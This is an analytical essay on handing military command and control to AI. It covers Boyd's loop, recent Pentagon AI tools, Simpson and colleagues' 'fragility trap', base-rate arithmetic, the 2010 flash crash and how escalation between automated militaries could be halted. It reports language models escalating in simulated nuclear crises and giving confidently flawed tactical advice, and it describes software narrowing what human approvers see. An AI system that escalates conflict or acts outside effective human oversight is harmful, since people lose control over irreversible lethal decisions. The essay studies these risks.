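# Handing military command and control to AI: the risk of fragility and the proposal for antifragile command systems

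## What command and control is and how AI entered it

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned military forces and the processes that commanders and their staffs use to direct them. It includes collecting and interpreting reports, developing plans and choosing among them, issuing orders and checking the results. Armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to AI. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (2021), Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues warned that handing command decisions to AI could make command fragile, and proposed a design that they expected to grow stronger from shocks. How far the warning holds depends heavily on which of the many C2 decisions are handed over.

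*Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) takes its definition from the US military's dictionary, under which C2 requires a properly designated commander, a body of forces and a mission. Because a commander's authority comes from being appointed, software can do much of a commander's work without having been given that authority.

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. At the tactical level, a company commander picks which side of a hill to attack from. At the operational, or campaign, level, a theatre commander (the officer in charge of all forces in a region) holds two divisions back for a river crossing next week instead of sending them to a front in trouble now. At the strategic level, a government decides whether to answer a missile attack with force. Simpson and colleagues reserve "C2" (command and control) for the theatre level and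 exclude systems that control single vehicles or small units. They also include the judgement of when battle is a proportionate response, which extends their subject toward the strategic level. The record of a computer that aims a gun at an incoming rocket should therefore be used with care when judging one that advises a theatre commander.

### From a sensor report to an order

Suppose a surveillance drone films forty vehicles driving at night toward a river. What happens between that film and an order?

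Command and control begins with sense-making, which means turning sensor data and reports into a picture of what is going on. Software can label vehicles in footage, match them against radar tracks and radio intercepts, and draw a column on a map. Its output is advice as long as an analyst can still open the raw footage. But the software also ranks and filters reports, and one that it ranks low may never reach anyone. In that case the software has in effect made a decision, though nobody in the headquarters would call it one. There is also the harder question of whether the column is the main attack or a feint.

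During planning, the staff develop courses of action, which are alternative plans for the commander to choose from. If an enemy column is approaching a bridge, for example, the plans might be to destroy the bridge, wait in ambush on the far bank, or let the column cross and then cut it off. AI can write such plans, estimate the fuel and time each would need, and compare them. A commander who picks one of three AI-written plans still makes a real choice, but only among the options the AI produced.

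At the approval step, the commander weighs the plans against the aim, the law and the danger to civilians, and authorises one. AI can advise the commander by estimating risk. It can also make the decision itself, if someone has set rules in advance under which software may release a strike when certain conditions hold.

The next step is execution, in which units receive orders and move while the staff watch the results. Software can draft the orders for an officer to sign. It can also reassign an aircraft to another target when its first target moves. This is a new decision, though a small one, and it may happen too fast for any staff to follow.

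### Boyd's loop and Brehmer's additions

The best-known model of this process is the OODA loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied strategy and cybernetics, the science of control and feedback. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. To orient, a commander interprets observations through analysis, experience and mental models. After acting, the commander observes again and repeats the loop. The US Marine Corps uses the loop in its doctrine as the basic sequence of command and control.

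Boyd meant the loop as a theory of winning and losing. As Simpson and colleagues summarise it, a force must adapt to its surroundings faster than its enemy, and if the two sides are otherwise equal, the one that completes the loop faster wins. The slower side keeps acting on a situation that has already changed, until its organisation collapses.

The condition "otherwise equal" matters because a headquarters can time how fast it goes through the loop but can't measure how well a commander is oriented. A tool that cuts the time from report to order therefore looks like progress in Boyd's own terms, whatever its effect on the quality of the judgement in between. Some writers extend this logic to a "battlefield singularity", a point at which machines decide too quickly for people to keep up. Simpson and colleagues complain that most military writing on AI treats it as a way to make command more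 responsive and pays less attention to what the responsiveness is for.

Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, had already tried to improve Boyd's OODA loop. According to Simpson and colleagues, who build their own design on his version, he objected that the original leaves out several functions a headquarters needs. These include the command concept, which is the commander's general idea of how to accomplish the mission, and planning, which turns that idea into tasks, timings and supplies. Brehmer's Dynamic OODA loop makes these functions explicit. It also adds delays and exit criteria, which matter more for the argument about AI.

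Suppose one full turn of the loop takes twelve hours: three to gather reports, one to decide, and eight for units to move and for the results to show. Software that cuts the decision from an hour to a minute shortens the turn by about 8 percent. It may even do harm, because a commander who can reconsider every minute will still see no effect from the first order for hours, and will be tempted to send a second correction in the meantime. Someone who keeps turning a shower tap before the hot water arrives gets scalded in the same way.

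Exit criteria are the conditions for stopping the loop, either because the force has achieved its mission or because it no longer can. Boyd's four steps include no exit criteria, so each action leads to another observation. That may be good enough for a fighter pilot in a dogfight, but a theatre headquarters also has to know when to stop fighting, and choosing targets faster does not help it decide that.

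### Mission command, and where the person stands

Long before computers, armies also reduced delay through mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates the aim and lets them decide how to achieve it. Simonetti and Tripodi trace the practice to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, who issued general directives because his battlefields were too large to run by detailed orders. Between the world wars, German doctrine extended this authority to junior leaders, and mission command remains part of US joint doctrine. It saves time because someone on the spot makes the decision. A lieutenant who sees an open bridge, for example, can take it without waiting for a reply.

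Simonetti and Tripodi fear that technology is undoing this. When a network shows a distant headquarters the same picture as the squad, commanders there are tempted to run the squad themselves, moving soldiers like chess pieces instead of coaching subordinates. If political leaders can also watch and direct tactical units, the operational level of command between them may disappear.

Delegating to a machine, which means letting it make a decision that a commander or staff officer would otherwise make, only partly resembles mission command. The military writer Donald Vandergriff, whom Simonetti and Tripodi quote, describes latitude as something officers receive in return for professionalism, after demanding selection and training. Armies have had well over a century to learn how much latitude to give a captain, and have only begun to work this out for software.

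The usual vocabulary for the person's role comes from Boyd's loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so a strike waits if they do nothing. With a human on the loop, a strike goes ahead unless the person monitoring it intervenes. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody is in a position to stop it in time. Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, but they think deciding will still need a human on the loop because it draws on judgement and professional experience.

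These labels fit single steps better than whole systems. In the river example, a commander could be in the loop when approving the strike but out of it when the software discarded the report of a second column further north.

### An old promise

Much of the hope people place in AI for command predates AI. The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Command in War* (1985) that the history of command is largely an endless quest for certainty about the enemy, the ground and weather, and one's own troops. Better communications never ended the quest, because more information took more time and staff to digest, and commanders who had it wanted still more. The armies he admired had mostly organised themselves to act well on less information, often by letting junior leaders decide.

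Even so, people kept promising that technology would give commanders a clear view of the battlefield. *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding* (Reynolds, 2022) collects American examples. In a 1969 speech, General William Westmoreland, then chief of staff of the US Army, predicted an automated battlefield on which commanders would always be aware of the whole scene. About thirty years later, Admiral William Owens wanted information technology to "lift the fog of war", the uncertainty commanders have to act in.

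The Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar research programme of the 1980s, included an AI battle-management system for the Navy. The programme had mixed results and generally fell short of its AI goals because it lacked the technology and money. The Army's Future Combat System, begun in the late 1990s, was meant to let soldiers "see first, understand first, act first". In 2012 the research organisation RAND judged it largely a failure, and listed among its faults that it was poor at automatically combining data into a common picture of the battlefield. By 2022 the Pentagon had a new strategy for linking its forces, organised around the words "sense", "make sense" and "act".

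This record probably counts less against AI now than it did when Reynolds wrote. The earlier programmes failed largely because the computers could not do the work, and current models can read, summarise and plan in ways that the planners of the 1980s could only describe. Reynolds's other reason for doubt, that an enemy tries to mislead, has held up better. A machine that reads faster can also be deceived faster.

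### AI in headquarters at the end of 2026

The most widespread use is an ordinary one. Service members, civilian staff and contractors use commercial language models through GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official's count that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used the portal, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure at almost the same time. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the officials were counting different things.

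Most of the work is far from combat. According to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, the military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy jobs in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and handles only unclassified material. Officials also intend to put such models on secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them much closer to operational planning.

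The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, is closer to operations. It merges sensor feeds and intelligence into one display and helps to identify targets. Harper (2026) reported in September that more than 100,000 personnel use it (*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Its use at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, is a good example of AI in sense-making. For *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, Vincent (2026) interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, about the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

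Samuelson put data specialists on the operations floor, where they built about 33 small applications in two weeks. One picked out incoming State Department cables that might affect the command's work, such as those about limits on bases or overflight. Another summarized the past 24 hours for the commanding general, including movements and late arrivals, in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. These figures come from one official and measure only time. Samuelson did not say how many relevant cables the first tool missed, which is the figure needed to judge how well it filters.

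MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports similar results from agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps on a user's behalf. One agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

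Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, brings AI agents into battle command. Its office said on AI.mil that the network's scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, the Department of War. It describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. Officials say that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

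Of the four steps above, this assurance covers approval. It leaves open how much the agents decide earlier, when they select which developments are critical and which options to show. The person's role is also somewhat unclear. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes the agents as recommending courses of action while people keep "supervisory roles", which sounds closer to being on the loop than in it.

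Some doubts about the programme concern what agents can do. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) and so must fail at tasks that need more. This limit applies to a single step, but agents work through many steps and can pass calculations to ordinary software, so the argument does not rule out much. A Pentagon intelligence-security official says in the same article that many defence offices are now building their own agents, and that tracking how each one performs is already a major challenge.

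Outsiders have little information with which to judge Agent Network, as no public account of its results seems to have followed the launch. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the office in charge, the Chief Digital and AI Office, became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. But Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in late November that the office's new website no longer included basic details of its priorities and structure, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven programme.

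Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends computer networks, has been more open about how it divides work between people and AI. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that, according to Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, his staff ask for each task whether to trust an agent to do it alone or have a person review the result. They watch how the agents perform, retrain them where needed, and gradually give them more freedom. Eubank said that, as of October, all of the agents' work still had a human in the loop.

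## The argument that delegated command becomes fragile

Army Cyber Command gives its agents more freedom as their record improves. That works when mistakes are common enough to notice and small enough to survive. Simpson and colleagues worry about command decisions in which mistakes are rare and disastrous. They warn of a "fragility trap," in which a headquarters automates one function after another and gets faster and better results each time, but becomes more likely to make a single mistake that loses the war.

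A clean record offers less protection than it seems to. A system that fails on average once in every 100 decisions has about a one-in-twenty chance of making 300 without a failure, and staff who had watched all 300 would probably trust it with bigger decisions.

The argument for the trap depends on four claims:

1. Command serves strategic aims, so a headquarters that decides quickly and wins battles can still fail.
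2. Every model of a war leaves things out, and some of them matter.
3. The cases a model handles worst include rare and extreme ones, where mistakes cost most.
4. Fast automation acts on a mistaken picture before anyone corrects it.

### What a model leaves out

Military command serves a government's strategic aims, which sometimes require not fighting. Software that scores targets by the number of vehicles a strike would destroy might recommend hitting a column that has just crossed into a neutral country, which could bring that country into the war. Simpson and colleagues doubt that anyone can turn a commander's sense of these aims into metrics to guide an AI. Their objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because a language model can take the commander's intent in ordinary prose, though it can still misread that intent.

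For their claim about omissions, Simpson and colleagues borrow the term "Platonic fold" from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk. It means the place where a tidy model stops matching the messy thing it describes. They illustrate how such a model works with a program that sorts enemy behaviour into four types. The program stores past observations as points in a space, where similar ones form clusters, and gives each new observation the label of the nearest cluster.

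Suppose the four labels are exercise, resupply, withdrawal and attack, and the enemy prepares an invasion under cover of earthquake relief. The program has no cluster for this. It will probably label the activity "resupply", possibly with a likelihood of 99 percent, because the new point lies much closer to that cluster than to the other three. The percentage only compares the four labels with one another, so it leaves out the chance that none of them fits.

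American forces faced a version of this problem during the Vietnam War. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos so they could attack the North Vietnamese supply system, but the enemy easily spoofed the sensors. A model that treats a signal as evidence of a supply column does not account for an enemy with reason to fake that signal.

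Omissions are often harmless, as when a road map leaves out the trees, but they are more dangerous in war because an enemy looks for them. Simpson and colleagues point out that an opponent will try to produce as large a shock as possible. They add that the outbreak of a conventional war between states, the event a headquarters most needs to detect, is very rare, so a model has few examples to learn from.

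Speed makes the mistake harder to correct. If a staff spends six hours on a plan, somebody may call a liaison officer and learn that there was no earthquake. Software that turns a report into an order in a minute removes that chance. Requiring a person to approve the order may not restore it, because software increasingly filters what that person sees, as Watson (2026) notes in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that autonomy is most useful in the conditions that make model failures most dangerous. For example, if the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone must operate autonomously and nobody can recall it.

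### Retraining and invented wars

One answer is to keep the model up to date by running one version while training its replacement on the latest data, then swapping the two and starting again. Simpson and colleagues accept that this can help a model follow a changing environment, but object that it may only produce newer versions of the same wrong picture. Suppose a model correctly labels troop movements near a border as an exercise 200 nights in a row. Each night's retraining raises its confidence in that label, so its confidence is highest on the night when the exercise becomes an invasion.

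Retraining also requires someone to find out what happened. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of military uses of trial-and-error learning, says commanders have to work with missing information, planted misinformation and delays in learning the truth. An army may wait years, for example, to learn why an enemy halted outside a city.

Another answer is synthetic data. No data exist for future wars, so designers can write cases by hand, alter real ones or run simulations. The Belfer Center at Harvard also expects that a shortage of real-world data will force the Pentagon to manage the risks of synthetic data. Simpson and colleagues see problems with both detailed and abstract simulations. In a detailed one, the software learns to do well in a narrow set of scenarios and depends on assumptions about cause and effect that are very hard to check. In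 an abstract one, it learns its designers' beliefs about how the enemy will fight. If the enemy then does something new, the software will mistake it for something familiar.

They quote a 2020 RAND study of machine learning in air operations, which warned that simulations of strategic decisions may correspond so little to reality that algorithms trained in them "will be effectively useless". Engineers can check a simulated missile against the flight of a real one, but they have no similar way to check a simulation of a government deciding whether to give up a province.

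This argument is persuasive against using invented wars to predict the next one, but weaker against using them as tests, because a simulation doesn't have to resemble the next war to reveal that a program misclassifies ambulances as troop carriers. Simpson and colleagues presumably agree, since their design, A3IC2, relies on extreme synthetic scenarios.

They also wrote before armed forces had general language models, which learn mostly from text instead of simulated battles. These models cover a far wider range of situations, but the written record of war has gaps too. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios adapted from conflicts since 1945. Of the four types of conflict, all nine did best on wars between states. The top model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.93 out of 1 on these and 0.75 on "hybrid" conflicts short of open war. The researchers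 think this is probably because training texts are full of well-documented wars between states. Hybrid conflicts may also be harder. No human officers took the test, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

### The limits-to-growth loop

Simpson and colleagues describe the trap as a case of "limits to growth", a standard pattern in systems research in which growth eventually triggers a force that stops it. A headquarters automates a function and becomes more responsive, which gives it a reason to automate another. It can safely begin with complicated functions, such as scheduling cargo flights, which have many parts that behave predictably. Later it automates complex functions, such as guessing how an enemy general will respond to a landing, where the parts react to one another. Each complex function it automates makes the headquarters depend more on how well its models match the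 war, until a rare event exposes a mismatch.

In many systems, the effects of a limit appear gradually. As a fishing fleet grows, each boat catches less, and the owners notice. An automated headquarters, however, may appear to keep improving until it fails. This makes the trap plausible but also hard to test, because for a long time the results would look the same as if automation were safe. The loop also has no numbers in it, so nobody can use it to work out how much automation is too much.

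### What 99 percent confidence is worth

Simpson and colleagues ask whether command improves if a headquarters is ready to use deadly force on a prediction made with 99 percent confidence, when an error in the remaining 1 percent of cases would probably have irreversible strategic consequences. They do not quantify this risk.

If each decision independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That comes to 50 percent after 69 decisions and 63 percent after 100.

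How much this matters depends on how much damage an error does. Suppose each success gains 1 and each failure loses 99. In 100 decisions the headquarters can expect 99 successes and one failure, so the gains and losses cancel. If a failure loses 9,999, the software has to be right 9,999 times in 10,000 to break even. If a failure destroys the headquarters or starts a nuclear war, the average is of little use, because there will be no later successes to make up the loss.

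Rare events add a further difficulty. Imagine an alarm that sounds before 99 percent of surprise attacks and also on 1 percent of days when no attack is coming. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, a million days would look like this:

| | Attack coming | No attack coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
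| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 percent, are real. A commander who struck first at every alarm would be wrong about 99 times in 100, even though the device is 99 percent accurate.

A second alarm of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. The chance of a real attack when both sound is then about 50 percent. The second alarm adds no information if both depend on the same faulty satellite feed.

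These calculations hold only if error rates stay fixed, errors are independent, and nobody catches an error before it does harm. War is likely to break the first two conditions. A decoy that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every other copy on the same day. A program that is right for 99 days and wrong about everything on the hundredth also has a 1 percent error rate, but its headquarters will face all the errors on a single day.

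Treating a program's 99 percent confidence as a 99 percent chance of being right assumes that the program is calibrated, meaning that 99 in 100 of the predictions it marks as 99 percent certain turn out to be true. Engineers can only check calibration against cases they already have, which don't include new kinds of enemy moves.

Li and colleagues offer some evidence that AI models give worse advice when their information is incomplete or contradictory. They removed sentences from their scenarios to imitate the fog of war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40 percent missing and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Contradictory reports lowered the score more than missing information did, to 0.48 when they replaced 40 percent of the tactical details. The models relied on whatever information was left, such as raw troop numbers, or picked one of two conflicting reports and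 ignored the other. They did not generally become more cautious or ask for clarification.

The researchers call such advice "confidently flawed", but they scored its quality and did not measure how confident the models were. AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored the advice against a checklist that rewarded choosing targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops. The checklist gave no points for requesting another reconnaissance flight, which may be what a good officer would do with 60 percent of the information missing.

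### Wallace's argument from control theory

Simpson and colleagues take much of their pessimism from Rodrick Wallace, a researcher at the New York State Psychiatric Institute who applies the mathematics of information and control to war. Wallace starts from the data rate theorem, an established result that a controller can keep an unstable system steady only if it receives information faster than the system generates uncertainty. Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait (2022), in *On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition*, give the example of driving fast at night on a twisting, potholed road. The faster the car goes, the more the driver has to see each second, and if the driver sees less than that, the car will leave the road, however good the driver is.

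Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved an exact version for a simple system in which each step multiplies any error by a factor *a* and adds a random disturbance. To stabilize the system, the controller needs a report at each step that can take at least ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different values, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down.

Much the same arithmetic applies to tracking an enemy column. Suppose a headquarters knows the column's position to within 1 kilometre of road, and this uncertainty grows 2.5 times every hour. By the formula, each hourly report must distinguish at least three values. Leaving random disturbances aside, a report of which third of the stretch the column is in reduces the uncertainty to 0.83 kilometres after the first hour, and the headquarters keeps track of it. A report of which half it is in leaves 1.25 kilometres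 after the first hour and more than 200 after a day, so a fairly small shortage of information is enough to lose the column.

*Carl von Clausewitz, the Fog-of-War, and the AI Revolution* (Wallace, 2018) extends the theorem to anything that perceives and chooses. The fog of war reduces the information coming in while the pace of fighting raises the amount needed, so Wallace expects performance to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually. After such a collapse, a weapon that picks its own targets would treat every possible target as an enemy.

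The extension is much less well established than the theorem. Kostina and colleagues assume a system with a known growth factor, and nobody knows the growth factor of a theatre of war. Wallace and colleagues extend control theory to cognition partly by analogy with thermodynamics, and they call one of their main approximations "very crude". Their work gives a reason to expect sudden failures but no estimate of how often they would happen.

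The controller in the proof by Kostina and colleagues can also recover from occasional very large shocks. It regularly checks whether the system is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches a wider and wider range until it finds the system again. An automated headquarters could perhaps do the same, if it could safely stop acting while it searched. But the proof deals with random shocks, and an enemy could time its shocks to exploit the pause.

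Wallace's argument also applies to people. Wallace (2022), in *How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction*, denies that any AI "or other cognitive systems" can be immune to failure against a sophisticated enemy, and Wallace (2025), in *Hallucination, panic, and exhaustion in embodied cognition*, includes individuals and institutions among these systems. *Canonical instabilities of autonomous weapons under fog-of-war constraints* begins with skilled human operators who repeatedly attacked their own side. A later book, *Hallucination and Panic in Autonomous Systems*, gives a reason to expect worse from machines. They lack the fast feedback that comes with having a body, though a theatre staff reading reports on screens doesn't get much of it either.

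### The flash crash of 2010

Simpson and colleagues, following Wallace, cite the stock market's "flash crashes" as an example of fast automation going wrong. Regulators investigated one such crash, on 6 May 2010, in great detail. Simpson and colleagues suggest that two highly automated militaries could likewise escalate suddenly into high-intensity war.

On May 6, 2010, markets were already nervous about European debt. Share indices were down more than 4 percent when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast, according to the final staff report of the two US market regulators, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In his statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton found no single culprit but singled out one firm's program, which was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index)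 worth over $4 billion.

According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began selling them too. Their selling increased the volume, so the program sold faster. For the next minute and a half, these traders mostly passed contracts back and forth among themselves.

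The program had started at 2:32 p.m. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level at the start of the day, according to the final report, quoted in the journal article *The Flash Crash*. The price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, Duffy (2010) told the Senate on behalf of CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as it does when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders. Buyers came back and the price rose.

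The pause covered only the futures. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on, and that a few securities fell as low as one cent. CME Group cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at a cent more than two minutes after the futures pause began, because orders had moved to exchanges with fewer buyers. When the preliminary report came out, people still disagreed about whether the New York slowdown had helped or hurt. Exchanges later cancelled the trades furthest from normal prices.

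In some ways the crash fits the argument well, as an example of a Platonic fold in a very simple program with no AI involved. The program set its selling pace by trading volume without taking price into account, and part of that volume came from traders reselling what it had just sold.

The 2010 flash crash fits the argument badly in other ways. Simpson and colleagues describe the causes of flash crashes as still unknown and imagine a war that begins with a loss of stability lasting milliseconds. In 2010 the trouble built up for 13 minutes before the last half-second, which left people time to stop the program, and regulators traced much of what happened. A presentation of *The Flash Crash* reports that high-frequency traders behaved as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash. The crash ended when buyers with a longer-term interest stepped in.

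### What would halt two automated militaries?

One country's software might move missile launchers out of their garages because the other country has switched on more radars. The other country's software might then treat the launchers as preparation for an attack and switch on still more radars. Each system would be responding partly to the effects of its own moves, as the selling program did. Watson reports that Chinese strategists put AI decision support at the centre of what they call intelligentized warfare, so both sides in a future crisis may well have such systems. The systems might also misread accidents, as language models did in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). In 86 percent of matches, the simulation escalated at least one move beyond what a model had chosen.

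The futures exchange could stop all E-mini trading at once because every order went through its computers. Two enemies have no shared system that could stop them both. Each could limit its own software without anyone else's consent, for example by requiring a person's approval or a ten-minute wait before any irreversible step. But like the New York slowdown, this would stop only part of the activity, and the side that waits may lose its launchers if the enemy keeps moving.

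The two governments could also agree in advance on a joint pause, with a telephone line for requesting one. After the crash, CME Group (2010) urged regulators to adopt uniform price limits across markets for a similar reason. Enemies would find a joint pause harder to arrange, since either might ask for one just when it needed time to bring up more forces. Physical delays would provide some pause without any agreement. An armoured division takes days to cross a country, which gives people time to ask what is going on, but missiles and cyberattacks leave much less time.

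Resuming after a halt is also risky. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an autonomous system that loses its communications link and then regains it for a few seconds. If the software reverses the steps it took when the link failed, it may restore its full permissions at once, and an enemy could fake a recovery to trigger this. A missile strike cannot be undone, whereas a stock exchange that reopens too early can pause again and cancel the worst trades.

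A market also has bargain hunters, who make money by ending a crash. In a military crisis, the nearest equivalent is two governments that both prefer not to fight. They can end the crisis only if a pause lasts long enough for them to find out what their systems have done.

### Compared with whom?

People also fail in novel situations. Military staffs have their own Platonic folds, in doctrine and in habits from the last war, and the base-rate calculation is the same whether a colonel or a program receives the alarm. A colonel may look for other evidence before acting, as officers have done during false nuclear alarms, but may also panic. Simpson and colleagues concede in their conclusion that human commanders face similar problems, and that lessons from military history could hinder commanders' thinking about a new situation.

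Machines may even be better at some of what the argument assigns to people. In experiments with RAID, a US military program that predicted enemy moves in real time, staff and players said in exit interviews that it evaluated the whole battlefield better than people did. According to *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), it kept track of every fireteam, a unit of a few soldiers, and single events did not distract it. The experiments involved small tactical fights, and work on detecting concealment and deception had not yet been done.

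Slow command can also be fatal. Simpson and colleagues themselves say that full AI control may be worth the risk against incoming hypersonic missiles, because doing nothing would be so harmful, but they want more human context for a decision to launch such missiles. Speed is one source of advantage, but Pfaff's US Army War College study, *Fighting with Data* (2026), puts more weight on systems that expose uncertainty and adapt better than the enemy's.

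To show that delegation makes command more fragile, Simpson and colleagues would need to compare how often software and staffs go wrong on the same decisions, how much harm those errors do, and how much harm comes from deciding too late. They give none of these figures, and the answer depends on them. Suppose software makes 100 decisions in a day with one failure, while a staff makes 40 with two failures. If each success adds 1 point and each staff failure subtracts 10, the staff score 18. The software scores higher only if its one failure subtracts less than 81. If the staff also lost 1 point for each of the 60 decisions they never reached, that threshold would rise to 141.

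## Arguments about prediction and command judgement

To score a headquarters at plus 1 for a success and minus 10 for a failure, someone must first decide what each is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, call this judgement, and they expect AI to make it more important. Their reasoning comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Machine learning makes prediction less expensive, so armed forces will use more of it and will need more good data and clear judgement to go with it.

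*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an earlier essay by the same authors, defines prediction as filling in missing information from the available data. Labelling a blurred shape as a tank is therefore as much a prediction as forecasting where the tank will be tomorrow. Judgement means setting the payoffs, or how good or bad each outcome would be. In the OODA loop, prediction is part of orienting and judgement is part of deciding.

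Suppose a commander can strike a convoy or let it pass. Striking enemy supplies gains 10 points, striking refugees carries a larger penalty, and letting the convoy pass scores zero. If the staff think the two are equally likely, a strike is worthwhile only when the penalty is below 10, so the commander should hold fire whether it is 50 or 500. If software makes the staff 95 percent sure that the convoy carries supplies, the threshold rises to 190. The commander should then strike if the penalty is 50 but not if it is 500, so someone has to judge which is right. At 99.9 percent the threshold is 9,990, and the commander should strike in either case. Better prediction therefore makes judgement more valuable only up to a point.

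Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) built the economic model behind the argument in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, and they add another condition, that the judgement must not be too difficult. A staff that can't say what a neutral country's goodwill is worth gains little from a more accurate forecast of how likely a strike is to lose it.

If people can make the judgement in advance, a commander can set a rule once and let machines apply it thousands of times, which concentrates power at the top. Otherwise someone, often junior, has to judge each prediction as it arrives. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses determine the treatment, while others, such as depression, leave much of the decision to the doctor and patient.

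### Four military tasks

The 2020 essay sorts tasks by how much data they come with and how hard the judgement is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Logistics and administration: machines have the advantage | Targeting: automation is risky |
| Difficult judgement | Intelligence and planning: people and machines work together | Strategy and command: people have the advantage |

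Ordering spare parts for trucks is a typical logistics task. A depot has years of records, and everyone agrees that the trucks should run. In targeting, the goal may be just as clear, such as destroying missile launchers, but the software may have few reliable images of launchers under camouflage and may hit a milk tanker instead. An intelligence staff has the reverse problem of too many reports and no fixed rule for which ones matter. A government deciding whether to widen a war has little relevant data and no agreed goal.

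Tasks can move from one category to another. For example, once an enemy starts bombing depots, last year's records can no longer be used to predict deliveries, and someone has to choose which brigade goes without fuel. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to cause such shifts on purpose, by changing the problem the AI has learned to solve. They also expect enemies to attack judgement through disinformation, moral controversy and attempts to split alliances.

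Even so, headquarters will not necessarily need more people. Pfaff cites a 2024 Georgetown University report which found that 20 fire support staff in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using AI, could do a job that took many more people during the Iraq War. But each of the 20 presumably has more influence on who gets hit.

In a Georgia Tech news release, Lindsay himself asked whether machines could take over judgement as well. Software could learn from a commander's past choices and predict the next one, which would turn judgement into another kind of prediction. That might work for choices a commander has made hundreds of times, such as which supply requests to fill first. But few commanders have ever decided whether to cross a border, so software would have few examples to learn from.

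### Does command need a kind of reasoning that machines lack?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that more data and computing power will never make AI much use in command, whether tactical or strategic. They say that machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from examples, while command requires abduction, or inferring the best explanation of what one sees, and that neither can replace the other.

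If the last 200 convoys on a road carried fuel, an officer can infer by induction that the next one probably will too. Suppose that tonight's convoy has no fuel trucks, the enemy's hospitals have sent their patients home and the enemy's radios have gone quiet. An officer who concludes from these signs that an attack is coming is reasoning by abduction, and may never have seen the three together.

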